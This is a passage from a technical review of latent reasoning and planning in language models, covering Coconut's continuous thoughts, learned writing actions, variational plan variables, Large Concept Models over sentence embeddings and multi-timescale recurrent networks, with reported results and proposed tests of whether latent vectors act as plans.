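Other groups agree about ProsQA. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the thoughts from four fine-tuned models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and never lost more than one point. They conclude that the models find the answer in a single pass over the question and then copy it forward. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) also reports that Coconut can solve ProsQA without its thoughts, though on school mathematics the thoughts do encode reasoning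 steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, found that deliberate changes to the thoughts had little effect on the output, and they describe the thoughts as placeholders that hide a reliance on shortcuts.

The shortcut seems to depend on what the model could already do. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, the networks needed the continuous thoughts. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without.

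Removing the thoughts is a crude test, though, because it probably disrupts the model as well as depriving it of information. Without them, Coconut scored 7.7% on GSM8K, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 that had never used any. Aswal and colleagues also trained a version whose curriculum stages sometimes came out of order. Removing the thoughts raised this version's GSM8K accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, perhaps because its training had retained more practice at writing steps.

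They got better evidence by giving the model a different problem and inserting the thoughts from the original one. On arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts shifted Coconut's output strongly towards the original problem, but on ProsQA it had almost no effect. Continuous thoughts can therefore carry content that affects the output, but whether they do depends on the task.

Adding more continuous thoughts doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Hao and colleagues saw steady gains on GSM8K as they went from zero to two thoughts per step. But *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that additional steps sometimes leave accuracy unchanged or lower it, because the model may revise a result that was already correct. The training method may cause some of this weakness. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut's reasoning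 pattern breaks down at test time and that a modification recovers a substantial amount of accuracy.

Newer versions have narrowed the accuracy gap with written reasoning but not closed it. *Beyond Imitation* (Zheng and Lee, 2026) compared several methods on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and four sets of mathematics problems. Written reasoning averaged 54.3% accuracy with about 25 tokens per problem, and Coconut averaged 41.7% with about 9. The paper's own method, which adds reinforcement learning and rewards thoughts that decode into consistent steps, averaged 47.7% with about 8.

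### An experiment to separate content from computation

Planning tokens allow the cleaner test. Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same solutions, with the same number of added tokens per step. One copy would get tokens of the correct types, another a single repeated token, and the third tokens of random types. The loss for the random copy should skip the added tokens, as it does for pause tokens, because no model can learn to predict random labels. The repeated-token copy is also needed because random labels might distract the model, as scrambled filler does.

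The more telling part of the experiment changes the planning token at test time. Suppose the model with arithmetic types has worked out that Alyana is 6 and has chosen "plus" for Anne's step. The researchers then replace "plus" with "minus" and change nothing else. If the token works as a plan, the model should write 6 − 2 = 4, which is wrong in a predictable way. If the token only provides extra computation, the model should still write 6 + 2 = 8.

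Continuous thoughts need a different comparison, because replacing them with random numbers would destroy the calculation along with any plan. Swapping in thoughts from another problem avoids this, but the swaps tried so far can't distinguish a plan from a partial result. That requires two problems with the same results up to the swap but different next steps. For example, Alyana could be 6 in both problems, with Anne two years older in the original and twice Alyana's age in the second. A model from the middle stage of Coconut's curriculum would make the outcome easy to see, because it works out Alyana's age in thoughts and Anne's in words. The researchers would run the original problem with the thoughts from the second. If the model writes 6 × 2 = 12, the thoughts carried the next operation. If it writes 6 + 2 = 8, they carried at most the number 6, and the model took the rest from the question.

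## Plan variables learned from text

Models learned planning tokens and continuous thoughts from worked solutions, which already divide a problem into steps. Most text doesn't have its steps marked. A Wikipedia biography usually moves from birth to education to career, but no labels show which sentences cover which part. If a model could learn plans from unmarked text, it could learn them from almost anything people have written. Such a plan is usually represented by a plan variable, *z*, a hidden quantity that the model infers from text and uses to generate the next stretch of text.

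### Writing actions from unlabelled articles

Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024), in *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, produced the missing labels automatically from about 285,000 Wikipedia articles:

1. A ready-made encoder turns every sentence into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 1,024 groups. Each group counts as one "writing action".
3. A small transformer, the planner, reads the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the group of the next one.
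4. The language model receives a vector for the predicted group, added to the hidden states in its last layers, and learns to write the sentence with this help.

The largest groups include ones about population figures, film plots, schools, and people's origins and careers. "He has a bachelor's degree from the University of Florida" belongs to a group about education. Some groups reflect a topic rather than a sentence's role in the article, such as one full of Italian people and places. Grouping discards most of the detail in a sentence's vector, but Cornille and colleagues expected the full vector to be too hard to predict. Other researchers do predict it.

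They measured the results in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 25 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Action given to the language model | GPT-2 small | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no training on Wikipedia articles | 32.89 | 13.08 |
| The same action every time | 26.69 | 11.81 |
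| Predicted action | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| True action | 23.92 | 10.99 |

Comparing against the first row overstates the benefit of plans, because those models had no further training on the articles. Compared with the second row, a fairer baseline, predicted actions lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 1.14, about 41% of the improvement from true actions. For OLMo, the share was 43%.

The gap between true and predicted actions shows that knowing the next sentence's type is useful and that the planner often gets it wrong, picking the right action only 24.7% of the time. But the gap doesn't show how much a better planner could gain. The true action is taken from the sentence the model is about to write, so it reveals part of that sentence, whereas the planner sees only earlier sentences. After giving a birthplace, some writers describe the person's parents and others their schooling, and no planner can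 predict that choice every time.

On average, 17 of the 1,024 actions gave a lower perplexity than even the true action. Some of these improvements were luck, since adding random noise to the true action's vector also lowered perplexity about half the time. But the best alternative action did better than the best noisy copy, so the groups don't quite capture the information the language model needs.

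Cornille and colleagues also checked whether the model followed its plan. They sorted each generated sentence into a group and compared that group with the planned action. The model trained on predicted actions matched the plan about 20% of the time. This is weak evidence of steering, because human authors, who never saw the plan, matched the planner's guess 24.7% of the time. A model trained on true actions matched about 40% of the time, which is hard to explain unless the action influenced the text. The sequences of actions in its text also looked more like those in real articles. However, its perplexity was 26.94, worse than with the same action for every sentence, because it had learned to rely on actions that the planner often gets wrong.

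### How much comes from the plan

The planner is an extra network, so it may help through added computation rather than through the writing actions. In *End-to-end Planner Training for Language Modeling*, a follow-up relevant to this question, Cornille, Mai and colleagues (2024) replaced the single chosen action with an average of all the action vectors, weighted by the planner's probabilities. Picking one action blocks the gradient, so averaging let them train the planner and the language model together. GPT-2's perplexity fell to 25.23.

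They also trained planners only to help predict the next token, without teaching them to predict writing actions. The best of these reached 25.80, compared with 26.69 for an average that weighted every action equally. For GPT-2, the extra network therefore accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5-point improvement, and learning to predict writing actions accounts for the rest. For OLMo, the extra network accounts for only 0.15 of 0.44 points. The writing actions seem to help both models, but by less than the first comparison suggests. Averaging also makes the plan harder to interpret, because a mixture of education, career and a thousand other actions has no simple name.

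In the original paper, the separate planner did 0.81 to 1.22 points better than a language model that predicted its own actions as planning tokens. This comparison is also doubtful, because the model that predicted its own actions had to train on true actions, and that kind of training worsened results by 1.39 points in the main experiment.

Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, extended the plan to as many as ten sentences. Their planner predicts actions one at a time, adding each to the context before predicting the next. It samples several sequences of actions, and the language model receives a summary of them all. With ten samples, perplexity was 25.56 for plans of one sentence, 25.35 for five and 25.32 for ten, so extending the plan beyond five sentences barely improved perplexity.

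With a single sampled plan of ten sentences, perplexity was 25.76, worse than the 25.54 of the original one-step planner. Planning further ahead helped only when the model could draw on several possible futures. Using several futures helps predict text, but it is closer to forecasting than to committing to one plan. Longer plans also didn't make the generated articles follow the structure of real ones more closely, though Mai and colleagues attribute this to a noisy measure.

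### The mathematics of a hidden plan

Writing actions get their meaning from clustering, before the language model starts to use them. A more general approach leaves the meaning of *z* to training. It assumes that every text *x* arises in two stages: a plan is drawn with probability *p*(*z*), called the prior, and the text is then drawn with probability *p*(*x*|*z*). Nobody observes the plan, so the probability of the text is a sum over every plan that could have led to it:

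*p*(*x*) = Σ_z *p*(*z*) *p*(*x*|*z*).

Suppose a biography has just given a birthplace, and the next sentence will cover either education, with probability 0.6, or career, with probability 0.4. The sentence turns out to be "She studied law in Ghent." Let its probability be 0.010 under the education plan and 0.001 under the career plan. Then

*p*(*x*) = 0.6 × 0.010 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0064.

The education plan contributes 0.0060 of this total, so after reading the sentence we can be about 94% sure that the plan was education. These updated probabilities, 94% and 6%, are the posterior.

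Summing over two plans is easy, but with 1,024 possible actions per sentence, an article of ten sentences has about 10³⁰ possible plans. If *z* is a vector of continuous numbers, the sum becomes an integral that is usually impossible to compute exactly.

Variational methods avoid the sum by using an approximate posterior *q*(*z*), a guess at the plan behind a given text. Training then maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the text:

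log *p*(*x*) ≥ E_q[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is the log-probability of the text given the plan, averaged over plans drawn from *q*. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far *q* is from the prior, and so penalises the information that *q* puts into *z*. The two sides are equal when *q* is the true posterior. In the example, log *p*(*x*) is −5.05. A guess of 94% and 6% reaches this value, with a first term of −4.75 and a penalty of 0.30. A guess that stays at the prior's 60% and 40% has no penalty, but its bound is only −5.53.

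Now suppose that the decoder, the part of the model that writes text from *z*, gives the sentence a probability of 0.0064 under both plans. The sum is still 0.0064, so the model predicts the text as well as before. But the posterior now equals the prior, so the 60/40 guess reaches −5.05 with no penalty. In this example, using the plan does not improve the objective. Early in training, when *q* is still inaccurate, the objective favours a decoder that does not use the plan.

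This failure is called posterior collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines it as *q*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*) for every text *x*. The plan then has no effect on the text, so the text reveals nothing about the plan, and the decoder "simply becomes a language model" (*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, 2018). Strong text decoders are especially prone to collapse because they can predict each word well from the words before it.

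The usual warning sign of posterior collapse is a KL term close to zero. One remedy is to start that term at a small weight and gradually increase it, but *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) reports that this often isn't enough. Another is to weaken the decoder so that it needs *z*. But the KL term may not be the only cause. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) notes that collapse can occur even when training maximises the exact probability of the text.

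### Continuous plans in Latent Thought Models

In *Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built language models in which *z* is a set of continuous vectors with a standard normal prior in every dimension. Two features of the design guard against collapse. The decoder sees only the previous 256 tokens, so information from earlier in the text can reach it only through *z*. The model also fits a separate *q* to each text, typically in 16 gradient steps, before making a small change to the decoder. A comparison model that used one shared network to compute *q* for all texts collapsed and produced repetitive writing.

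The largest Latent Thought Model has 76 million parameters and reached a perplexity of at most 5.58 on held-out web text. GPT-2 Large, with ten times as many parameters, scored about 11.5. However, the smaller model used about six times as much computation per training token because it has to fit *z*.

Low perplexity doesn't show that *z* is a plan. To score a text, the model fits *z* to the whole text, and the KL term penalizes the information this adds. The score is valid, but *z* may only summarize text that is already written. The model's advantage is smaller in generation, where *z* has to come first. When the model sampled *z* from the prior and wrote freely, its text had a perplexity of 87.1 under a separate language model, worse than the 60.4 for GPT-2 Large's text.

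The model did better when it fitted *z* to a 50-token opening and continued from there. Its continuations resembled human text slightly more than GPT-2 Medium's, scoring 0.974 against 0.955. Always choosing the most likely token barely changed the score, and Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that *z* leaves the decoder few choices.

The next system from Kong, Zhao and colleagues, described in *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026), revises the plan. It fits *z* to a mathematics question, generates a solution, refits *z* to the question and solution together, and generates again. After 30 rounds, it keeps the solution to which the model gives the highest probability. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 25.9% with one round to 31.5% with 30. The model has only 0.2 billion parameters, while a 3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the same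 written solutions scored 22.7%.

The main results lack a control that draws 30 solutions from an unrevised *z* and keeps the most probable one, so the gain may come from choosing among more attempts. Refitting can also reinforce a mistake, because it moves *z* towards whatever the model has just written. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on probable solutions usually being correct, which requires clean training data.

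### A planner that never sees the text

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* separates the plan from the text more strictly. Its method, PLaT, has a planner that produces a series of vectors, each computed from the question and the vectors before it. A decoder then turns the vectors into text. In the main setting, each vector becomes one segment of up to eight tokens. The decoder receives only that vector and the words it has already written in the segment, and the planner never receives the decoder's text. Because the decoder doesn't receive the question, it has to rely on the vector, which makes collapse unlikely.

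Unlike writing actions, these vectors come from worked solutions. Training cuts each solution into eight-token pieces and adjusts the planner and decoder together until each vector yields the corresponding piece. Nobody labels the plans, but every vector has a piece of correct reasoning as its target. A vector therefore needs to hold only what the decoder needs to produce its piece. In the ages problem, a vector that produces "10 − 4 = 6" needn't contain a strategy for finding Anne's age.

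The results below are for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. CODI is a rival method that trains hidden reasoning to match the hidden states of a model that writes out its reasoning steps.

| Method | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct answer in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 50.0% | 93.2% |
| CODI | 54.6% | 72.4% |
| PLaT | 36.2% | 80.6% |
| Coconut | 27.5% | 58.1% |

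PLaT is weak on a single attempt, but given 128 attempts, it finds a correct answer more often than the other hidden methods. This helps only if something else can pick out the correct answer. Written reasoning is better on both measures. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a version of PLaT trained on longer solutions got 2.5% right on a single attempt, against 16.2% for written reasoning.

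The many attempts help because PLaT's output is varied. Ten samples from the same vector gave 4.6 different segments on average, and a lenient automatic judge accepted 4.3 of them. Near the end of a solution, PLaT still produced 3.5 different segments, compared with 1.9 for written reasoning.

The planner is deterministic, so it always produces the same plan vectors for a given question, and all the variety comes from the decoder. In one example, the hidden plan didn't determine even the sign of the answer. From the same state, the decoder gave −10 when it chose the most likely tokens and the correct answer, 10, in a random sample.

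### Rewards instead of imitation

A model that imitates written solutions learns one way to solve each problem, although there may be several. In the ages problem, one could also work out that Anne is two years younger than Chenny and subtract once, 10 − 2 = 8.

Zheng and Lee use imitation for a first stage and then let the model explore. In the first stage, the model computes a mean and a spread for each continuous thought and samples the thought from that range. A second language model learns to translate the thoughts back into written steps. In the second stage, reinforcement learning samples several chains of thoughts for each question and makes the better-rewarded chains more likely. The reward is

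(1 + 0.1 × coherence) × correctness + 0.5 × format,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and format is 1 if the answer appears in the required form. Coherence is the share of translated equations whose result appears again in a later equation or in the answer. If the thoughts translate as 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 + 2 = 8, followed by the answer 8, coherence is 1. If the second equation is 5 + 3 = 8 instead, nothing uses the 6, and coherence drops to 0.5.

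Reinforcement learning added 1.9 points to the model's average accuracy. Rewarding only coherence and format still added 0.9 points, so coherent chains tend to be better. After training, the translated thoughts showed a wider range of approaches to the same problem.

However, reinforcement learning raised plain Coconut's accuracy by twice as much, 3.8 points, without any translation of its thoughts. Removing the learned spread from Zheng and Lee's full method lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. Feedback on answers therefore seems to matter more than the plan's special structure.

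### Does changing the plan change the text?

As with planning tokens, the direct test of whether *z* works as a plan is to change *z* alone and see whether the text follows the new plan. Perplexity and accuracy cannot show this.

Writing actions are the easiest to test because many of them have recognisable content. Researchers could give the language model the same biography opening with the education action and with the career action, and compare how often the next sentence is about a career. Cornille and colleagues' match rates come close to this test, but they don't compare two actions in the same context.

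The vectors in a Latent Thought Model have no such labels. One could fit one *z* to a text that goes from education to career and a second *z* to a text with the reverse order, then generate from each with the same opening. If *z* holds a plan, the order of topics should change with *z*. A general drift towards the other text's subject would be weaker evidence.

In PLaT, changing a vector will almost certainly change its segment, because the decoder has little other input. The effect on later segments is more informative. Suppose researchers replace the vector that decodes as "10 − 4 = 6" with one that decodes as "10 − 5 = 5", and let the planner continue. If the next segment is "5 + 2 = 7", the planner is using the value that the decoder wrote out. If it is still "6 + 2 = 8", the decoded text was a misleading account of the computation. The PLaT paper leaves this kind of test to future work.

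Zheng and Lee's model needs the same test, especially after reinforcement learning. Their coherence reward favours thoughts that translate into a tidy chain of equations, even if the model reached its answer some other way.

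## Planning over sentence embeddings

Cornille and colleagues predicted only a rough type for each coming sentence. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta (2024) tried to predict the sentence's full embedding, a single vector that stands for the meaning of the whole sentence. Their language model takes sentence embeddings as input and predicts the next one. They argue that ordinary language models lack explicit planning at several levels of abstraction. They compare such planning to how a researcher prepares a talk, deciding the order of the ideas but not the exact words.

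The comparison holds only if a sentence vector works like a line in an outline. The vector may instead be just the next sentence in another format, in which case predicting it adds no level of planning.

### From sentences to vectors and back

The Large Concept Model (LCM) continues a text in four steps:

1. A program splits the text so far into sentences and breaks up very long ones.
2. An encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
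3. A transformer reads these vectors and predicts the next one.
4. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into words.

The encoder and decoder are frozen, meaning their weights stay fixed while the transformer in step 3 learns. According to *SONAR* (2023), the decoder attends only to the single vector as it generates text, so that vector has to hold the whole content of the sentence.

SONAR covers 200 languages, and the same vector can be decoded into English or Welsh. Barrault and colleagues trained the LCM only on English, but its summaries in six languages that Llama 3.1 8B officially supports scored slightly higher on average than Llama's. The vectors therefore seem to represent meaning rather than wording. A plan must do this too, but each vector still represents only one sentence.

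### Why the average of two sentences fails

The simplest way to train step 3 is to penalise the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one. This goes wrong whenever a text could continue in more than one way.

Suppose a biography has just given a birthplace, and two next sentences are equally likely. "She studied law in Ghent" has the vector (1, 0), and "She joined her father's bakery" has the vector (0, 1). If the model always predicts the first, its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1. Picking one at random gives the same average. Predicting the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) gives an error of 0.5 every time. Training therefore favours the midpoint, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. An ordinary language model avoids this problem because it can give "studied" and "joined" a probability of 50% each and then choose one.

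Barrault and colleagues saw this pattern in models of about 1.6 billion parameters. On short stories, the squared-error model's vectors were closer to the true next sentence than those of a diffusion model, described below (an average distance of 0.177 against 0.233). When the researchers decoded the vectors into words and encoded those words again, the advantage disappeared (0.237 against 0.231). The squared-error model had produced vectors that were close to the right answer but didn't decode to it.

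Diffusion makes the model choose one next sentence. Training mixes random noise into the true next vector, and the network learns to recover the clean vector from the noisy one and the preceding sentences. To write, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in 40 steps. The first estimate may still lie near the midpoint between two possible sentences, but the noise leaves the draft slightly closer to one of them, and later steps move it the rest of the way.

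The quantised version replaces the vector with a series of choices from 64 codebooks, each containing 8,192 reference vectors. The first choice gives a rough position, and each later one adds a correction. One variant predicts a probability for every entry, much as a language model does for tokens. However, SONAR's vectors are hard to quantise accurately, and even with all 64 codebooks, the original decoder reached only about 70% of its usual reconstruction score.

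After further training on story writing, the squared-error model scored 0.48 on an automatic measure of coherence that runs from 0 to 1. The two quantised versions scored 0.70 and 0.85, and the two diffusion versions 0.94 and 0.97. A Llama-style model of similar size, trained on the same text, scored 0.98. This is the paper's fairest comparison with an ordinary model, and it shows no benefit from working at the sentence level.

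### Summaries and expansions

Barrault and colleagues then trained a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens, or 142 billion sentences. They compared it with ordinary models of similar size at summarising news articles and expanding summaries into longer texts. The results below are for CNN DailyMail, a collection of news stories. Overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording reappears in the same order. Fluency is a classifier's average estimate of the probability that a sentence is acceptable English.

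| Model | Summary overlap | Summary fluency | Expansion overlap | Expansion fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM 7B | 36.5 | 0.77 | 30.9 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 0.97 | 34.2 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0 | 0.97 | 37.8 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.1 | 0.96 | 35.5 | 0.95 |

The LCM's summaries matched the references slightly better than the other models' summaries did. Its lead was larger on XSum, where the summary is usually one sentence: it scored 23.7 and Mistral scored 21.2. But another classifier estimated only a 28% chance that the LCM's XSum summaries captured the main ideas, compared with 45% to 66% for the ordinary models. Barrault and colleagues suspect that such classifiers give higher scores to text from language models. Human-written summaries scored only 42%, which is consistent with that suspicion but still well above the LCM's score.

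The LCM did worst at expansion, where a planning level should help most because the model has to organise a long text from a short one. Overlap is a poor measure for this task, since a good expansion needn't resemble the original article, but the LCM's low fluency is a more serious problem. The LCM was also well behind Llama when summarising documents of about 5,000 words, with an overlap of 26.9 against Llama's 37.7 for the shortest summaries.

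### A plan vector for a whole passage

The same paper contains an experiment closer to planning in the ordinary sense. The model predicts sentence vectors until it produces a "break" vector, which marks the end of a paragraph. It then predicts a plan vector for what comes next and writes the following sentences with that vector in its context. Barrault and colleagues envisage a separate planning model whose plans might take several vectors, but they tested a single model that both plans and writes, using one vector per plan.

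The training plans came from documents split into about 320 million paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a short description of each paragraph's topic, which SONAR could encode like any other sentence. The comparison model had the same number of parameters and trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but without breaks or plans.

The planning version scored 2.82 out of 5 for coherence, and the comparison model scored 2.74. The difference is statistically significant but small. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the topic descriptions and also judged the texts, so it may have favoured texts organised around that kind of description. Its scores agreed only moderately with human scores. The plan vectors also gave the model extra positions at which to compute, as pause tokens do. The experiment had no version with breaks but empty plans, so the results don't show how much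 of the gain came from the plans' content.

### Where sentence vectors break

Some sentence vectors are fragile, meaning that a small change makes them decode to something quite different. Barrault and colleagues added noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and compared the decoded results with the originals. The most fragile 5% typically contained links, references, identifiers or numbers. This is a serious weakness for plans. If the Lisbon agent's next sentence is "Book the 17:40 flight for 212 euros", a small prediction error could change the time or the price while leaving the general idea intact.

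Training the decoder on noisy vectors raised its reconstruction score on web text from 75.7 to 87.5 out of 100. Sentences of more than 250 characters were still especially hard to recover, and cutting them in the wrong place can produce fragments that are even more fragile.

Sentences are also awkward units to predict. A long sentence may contain several ideas, and most sentences in a large collection of text occur only once, so the model rarely trains on the same target twice.

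Using a frozen encoder also causes problems. SONAR was trained mainly on translations of fairly short sentences, to place sentences with the same meaning close together. That training does nothing to arrange loosely related sentences usefully, but a model relies on those relations to predict what comes next. Training the encoder together with the predictor might help, but Barrault and colleagues warn that the vectors could then stop representing meaning the same way across languages.

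### Scoring the words instead of the vector

*SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) keeps the SONAR vectors but changes the training target. The model predicts a vector and passes it through the frozen decoder. The loss depends on the probability the decoder gives each word of the true sentence. The gradient flows back through the decoder, so the model learns which vectors produce the right words, not merely which ones lie near the true sentence's vector.

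This makes averaging less harmful, but it can also leave the decoder to determine what the sentence is about. In the biography example, the best vector may be one from which the decoder assigns substantial probability to both "studied" and "joined". The vector would then hold a set of options rather than a plan.

Dragunov and colleagues trained this model, two versions of the LCM and an ordinary language model on simple children's stories. GPT-4o graded the results. For the largest models, it gave these scores:

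| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Squared-error LCM | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The new loss clearly improves on both LCMs. But the ordinary model does better on both grammar and plot, even though planning whole sentences ahead should help with plot.

Dragunov and colleagues also trained the decoder instead of keeping it frozen. This didn't noticeably improve summaries, but accuracy at retrieving exact numbers from long texts rose from 21.6% to 41%. The frozen decoder had therefore caused some of the errors with numbers.

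The SONAR-LLM paper calculates that its model needs less computation than an ordinary model for texts longer than about 4,096 tokens. The calculation assumes sentences of 60 tokens, about three times the average in Meta's training data. With shorter sentences, the same text would require more vectors, and the model would save less computation.

### Shorter chunks and a better loss

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compresses chunks of four tokens instead of whole sentences. Its first encoder needed only ten numbers per chunk to recover over 99.9% of the tokens, but the vectors were so fragile that a language model couldn't learn to predict them well. A version with 128 numbers per chunk, trained with noise and with parts of the input missing, kept the same accuracy even when its vectors were substantially disturbed.

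They also found a loss that doesn't reward averaging. The model produces several random predictions for each chunk, and the loss is

2 × (average distance from a prediction to the true vector) − (average distance between two predictions).

The second term rewards variety. In the biography example, a model that always predicts the midpoint gets 1.41 − 0 = 1.41. A model that picks each sentence half the time gets 1.41 − 0.71 = 0.71, which is now the better score. With squared distances in the same formula, both models would get exactly 1, so training would not favour real sentences over the midpoint. When Shao and colleagues tried squared distances, the model scored 0 on their measure of language modelling, where higher is better, compared with 4.70 for the version above.

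This approach saves computation by taking fewer steps. A model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, slightly below the 6.05 of an ordinary transformer with 281 million, but needed 44% less computation for training and 34% less for generation. When each vector represented a single token, the model needed more computation than an ordinary transformer and performed worse. The vectors are compressed text by design, since four tokens are rarely a full clause and the encoder processes each chunk without its context.

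### Predicting a concept alongside the words

Other models keep the ordinary stream of tokens and add a vector that describes what comes next. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) average the hidden states of every four tokens and call the result a concept. An extra module predicts the next concept from the earlier ones, and the model adds this prediction to the hidden states it uses to generate the next tokens. The prediction is a weighted mixture of learned reference vectors, trained with squared error, so it can still be an average of several possible continuations. This is less of a problem here because the model also sees the preceding words and needs only rough guidance from the concept.

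The fairest comparison gives the baseline two extra ordinary layers, so that both models have about the same number of parameters. With 1.5 billion parameters, the concept model averaged 45.1% on nine tests and the baseline 43.5%, although the concept layers need less computation. ContextLM, which has a concept level but no explicit concept to predict, scored 45.0%, so almost all of the gain came from processing the text in groups. When Liu and colleagues added the method to an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it averaged 47.6%, compared with 47.5% for the same model with further training and no new layers.

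The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes the largest test so far, a model with 8.9 billion parameters trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. It reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model, with 51.3% of the tokens, and ended up 6 points ahead on GSM8K. But it is larger than OLMo and has additional connections between its layers. Against an ordinary model of the same size, it came close to the same training loss with 85% of the computation, a much smaller saving than the OLMo comparison suggests. Controlled experiments in the report indicate that both the architecture and the concept-prediction target contributed to the improvement.

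Dynamic Large Concept Models, which Liu and colleagues mention as related work, apply H-Net's learned chunk boundaries to tokens.

### What the decoded sentence leaves out

Anyone can decode a vector the LCM predicts and read the sentence, which seems to make the model unusually easy to inspect. The plan vectors can be read the same way, since they imitate encoded topic descriptions. But the model's next prediction uses the vector, not the decoded words. Because a vector can hold far more information than the words do, two vectors could decode to the same sentence and still lead to different continuations.

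The frozen encoder offers some protection against hidden plans. During training, the LCM's context consists of real sentences that SONAR encoded one at a time, so their vectors can't contain a plan for later sentences beyond what the words suggest. The model therefore isn't trained to pass hidden information to itself through these vectors. A predicted vector may still differ from any real encoding in ways that affect the next sentence, but this would be more like an accident than a learned code.

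Concept-prediction models lack this protection. Their concepts come from the network's own hidden states, which training encourages to keep whatever helps predict the next concept, and no separate decoder turns a concept into a sentence. At the other extreme, Shao and colleagues' model decodes each vector into tokens and feeds only the tokens back. This was more accurate than feeding back the vectors, scoring 4.70 against 3.25.

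### Separating a plan from a compressed sentence

A sentence vector forms before its words, but it remains unknown whether it guides anything beyond its own sentence.

Researchers could run the LCM several times from the same opening with the same random noise. In one run, the model would continue from its predicted vector as usual. In another, the researchers would decode that vector into a sentence, encode the sentence again and let the model continue from the new vector. If both runs go on to cover the same topics, the original vector contributed nothing beyond its sentence. If they diverge, it may have carried something that the words left out. A third run, with a random change to the original vector as large as the one caused by re-encoding, would show whether any disturbance of that size makes the runs diverge.

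The plan vectors allow a more direct test of whether a plan guides more than one sentence. After the sentence about the birthplace, researchers could give the model a plan vector for "her education" in one run and "her career" in another, but force the same next sentence in both, such as "She moved to Ghent at eighteen." If the sentences after that are about lectures in one run and jobs in the other, the vector is guiding several steps. If they are the same in both runs, its influence ended with the forced sentence.

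## Networks that run at several speeds

The Large Concept Model's higher-level units are sentences, which a program separates using punctuation before the network reads the text. Letters, sounds and sensor readings rarely come with such marks, so the designer of a slower level above them has to decide how to time its updates. The designer can fix a schedule in advance, apply a rule such as "after every space", or let the network learn when to update. Researchers have tried all three since the early 1990s, first to help recurrent networks remember and later to reduce the computation transformers need.

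### Slow states as memory

In *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, from the early 1990s, Schmidhuber trained a lower recurrent network to predict its next input and passed only the inputs it failed to predict to a higher network. Suppose the lower network has learned to spell and reads "a flight to Lisbon" letter by letter. It can't predict the "L", because many places could follow "to", but it may well predict "bon" after "Lis". The higher network updates only when it receives an unpredicted letter, such as the "L", along with that letter's position. It therefore updates more often when the text is harder to predict.

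This method loses no information, since the lower network can regenerate every letter it predicted. The higher network receives a shorter record of the same past. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression*, concludes that only unexpected inputs can be relevant.

Schmidhuber also tried to make the second level unnecessary. He trained the lower network to predict the higher network's state as well as its own next input, so that it would learn what the higher one had learned. The lower network then mispredicts fewer inputs, and ideally the higher network is no longer needed. On tasks with 20 steps between related events, conventional training made no progress in more than a million sequences, while most runs of the two-network system needed fewer than 5,000. By the end, the lower network had units that could bridge the gap, so it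 could perform the task alone.

El Hihi and Bengio (1995), in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, explain that slow states help by preserving more of the error signal during training. The signal travels from a late step back to an early one, and every update on the way multiplies it by some factor. If each factor is 0.9, 100 updates shrink the signal to about 0.00003 of its original size. A state that updates only every tenth step goes through 10 updates over the same stretch, which leaves about 0.35 of the signal.

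The first test compared networks with one to six time scales on sequences of up to 100 steps. Only the first three steps showed which of two classes a sequence belonged to, and the rest was noise. Adding time scales clearly reduced errors. It also helped in a second test, but that test favoured networks of the same kind because a network with four time scales had generated the data.

### Clocks set in advance

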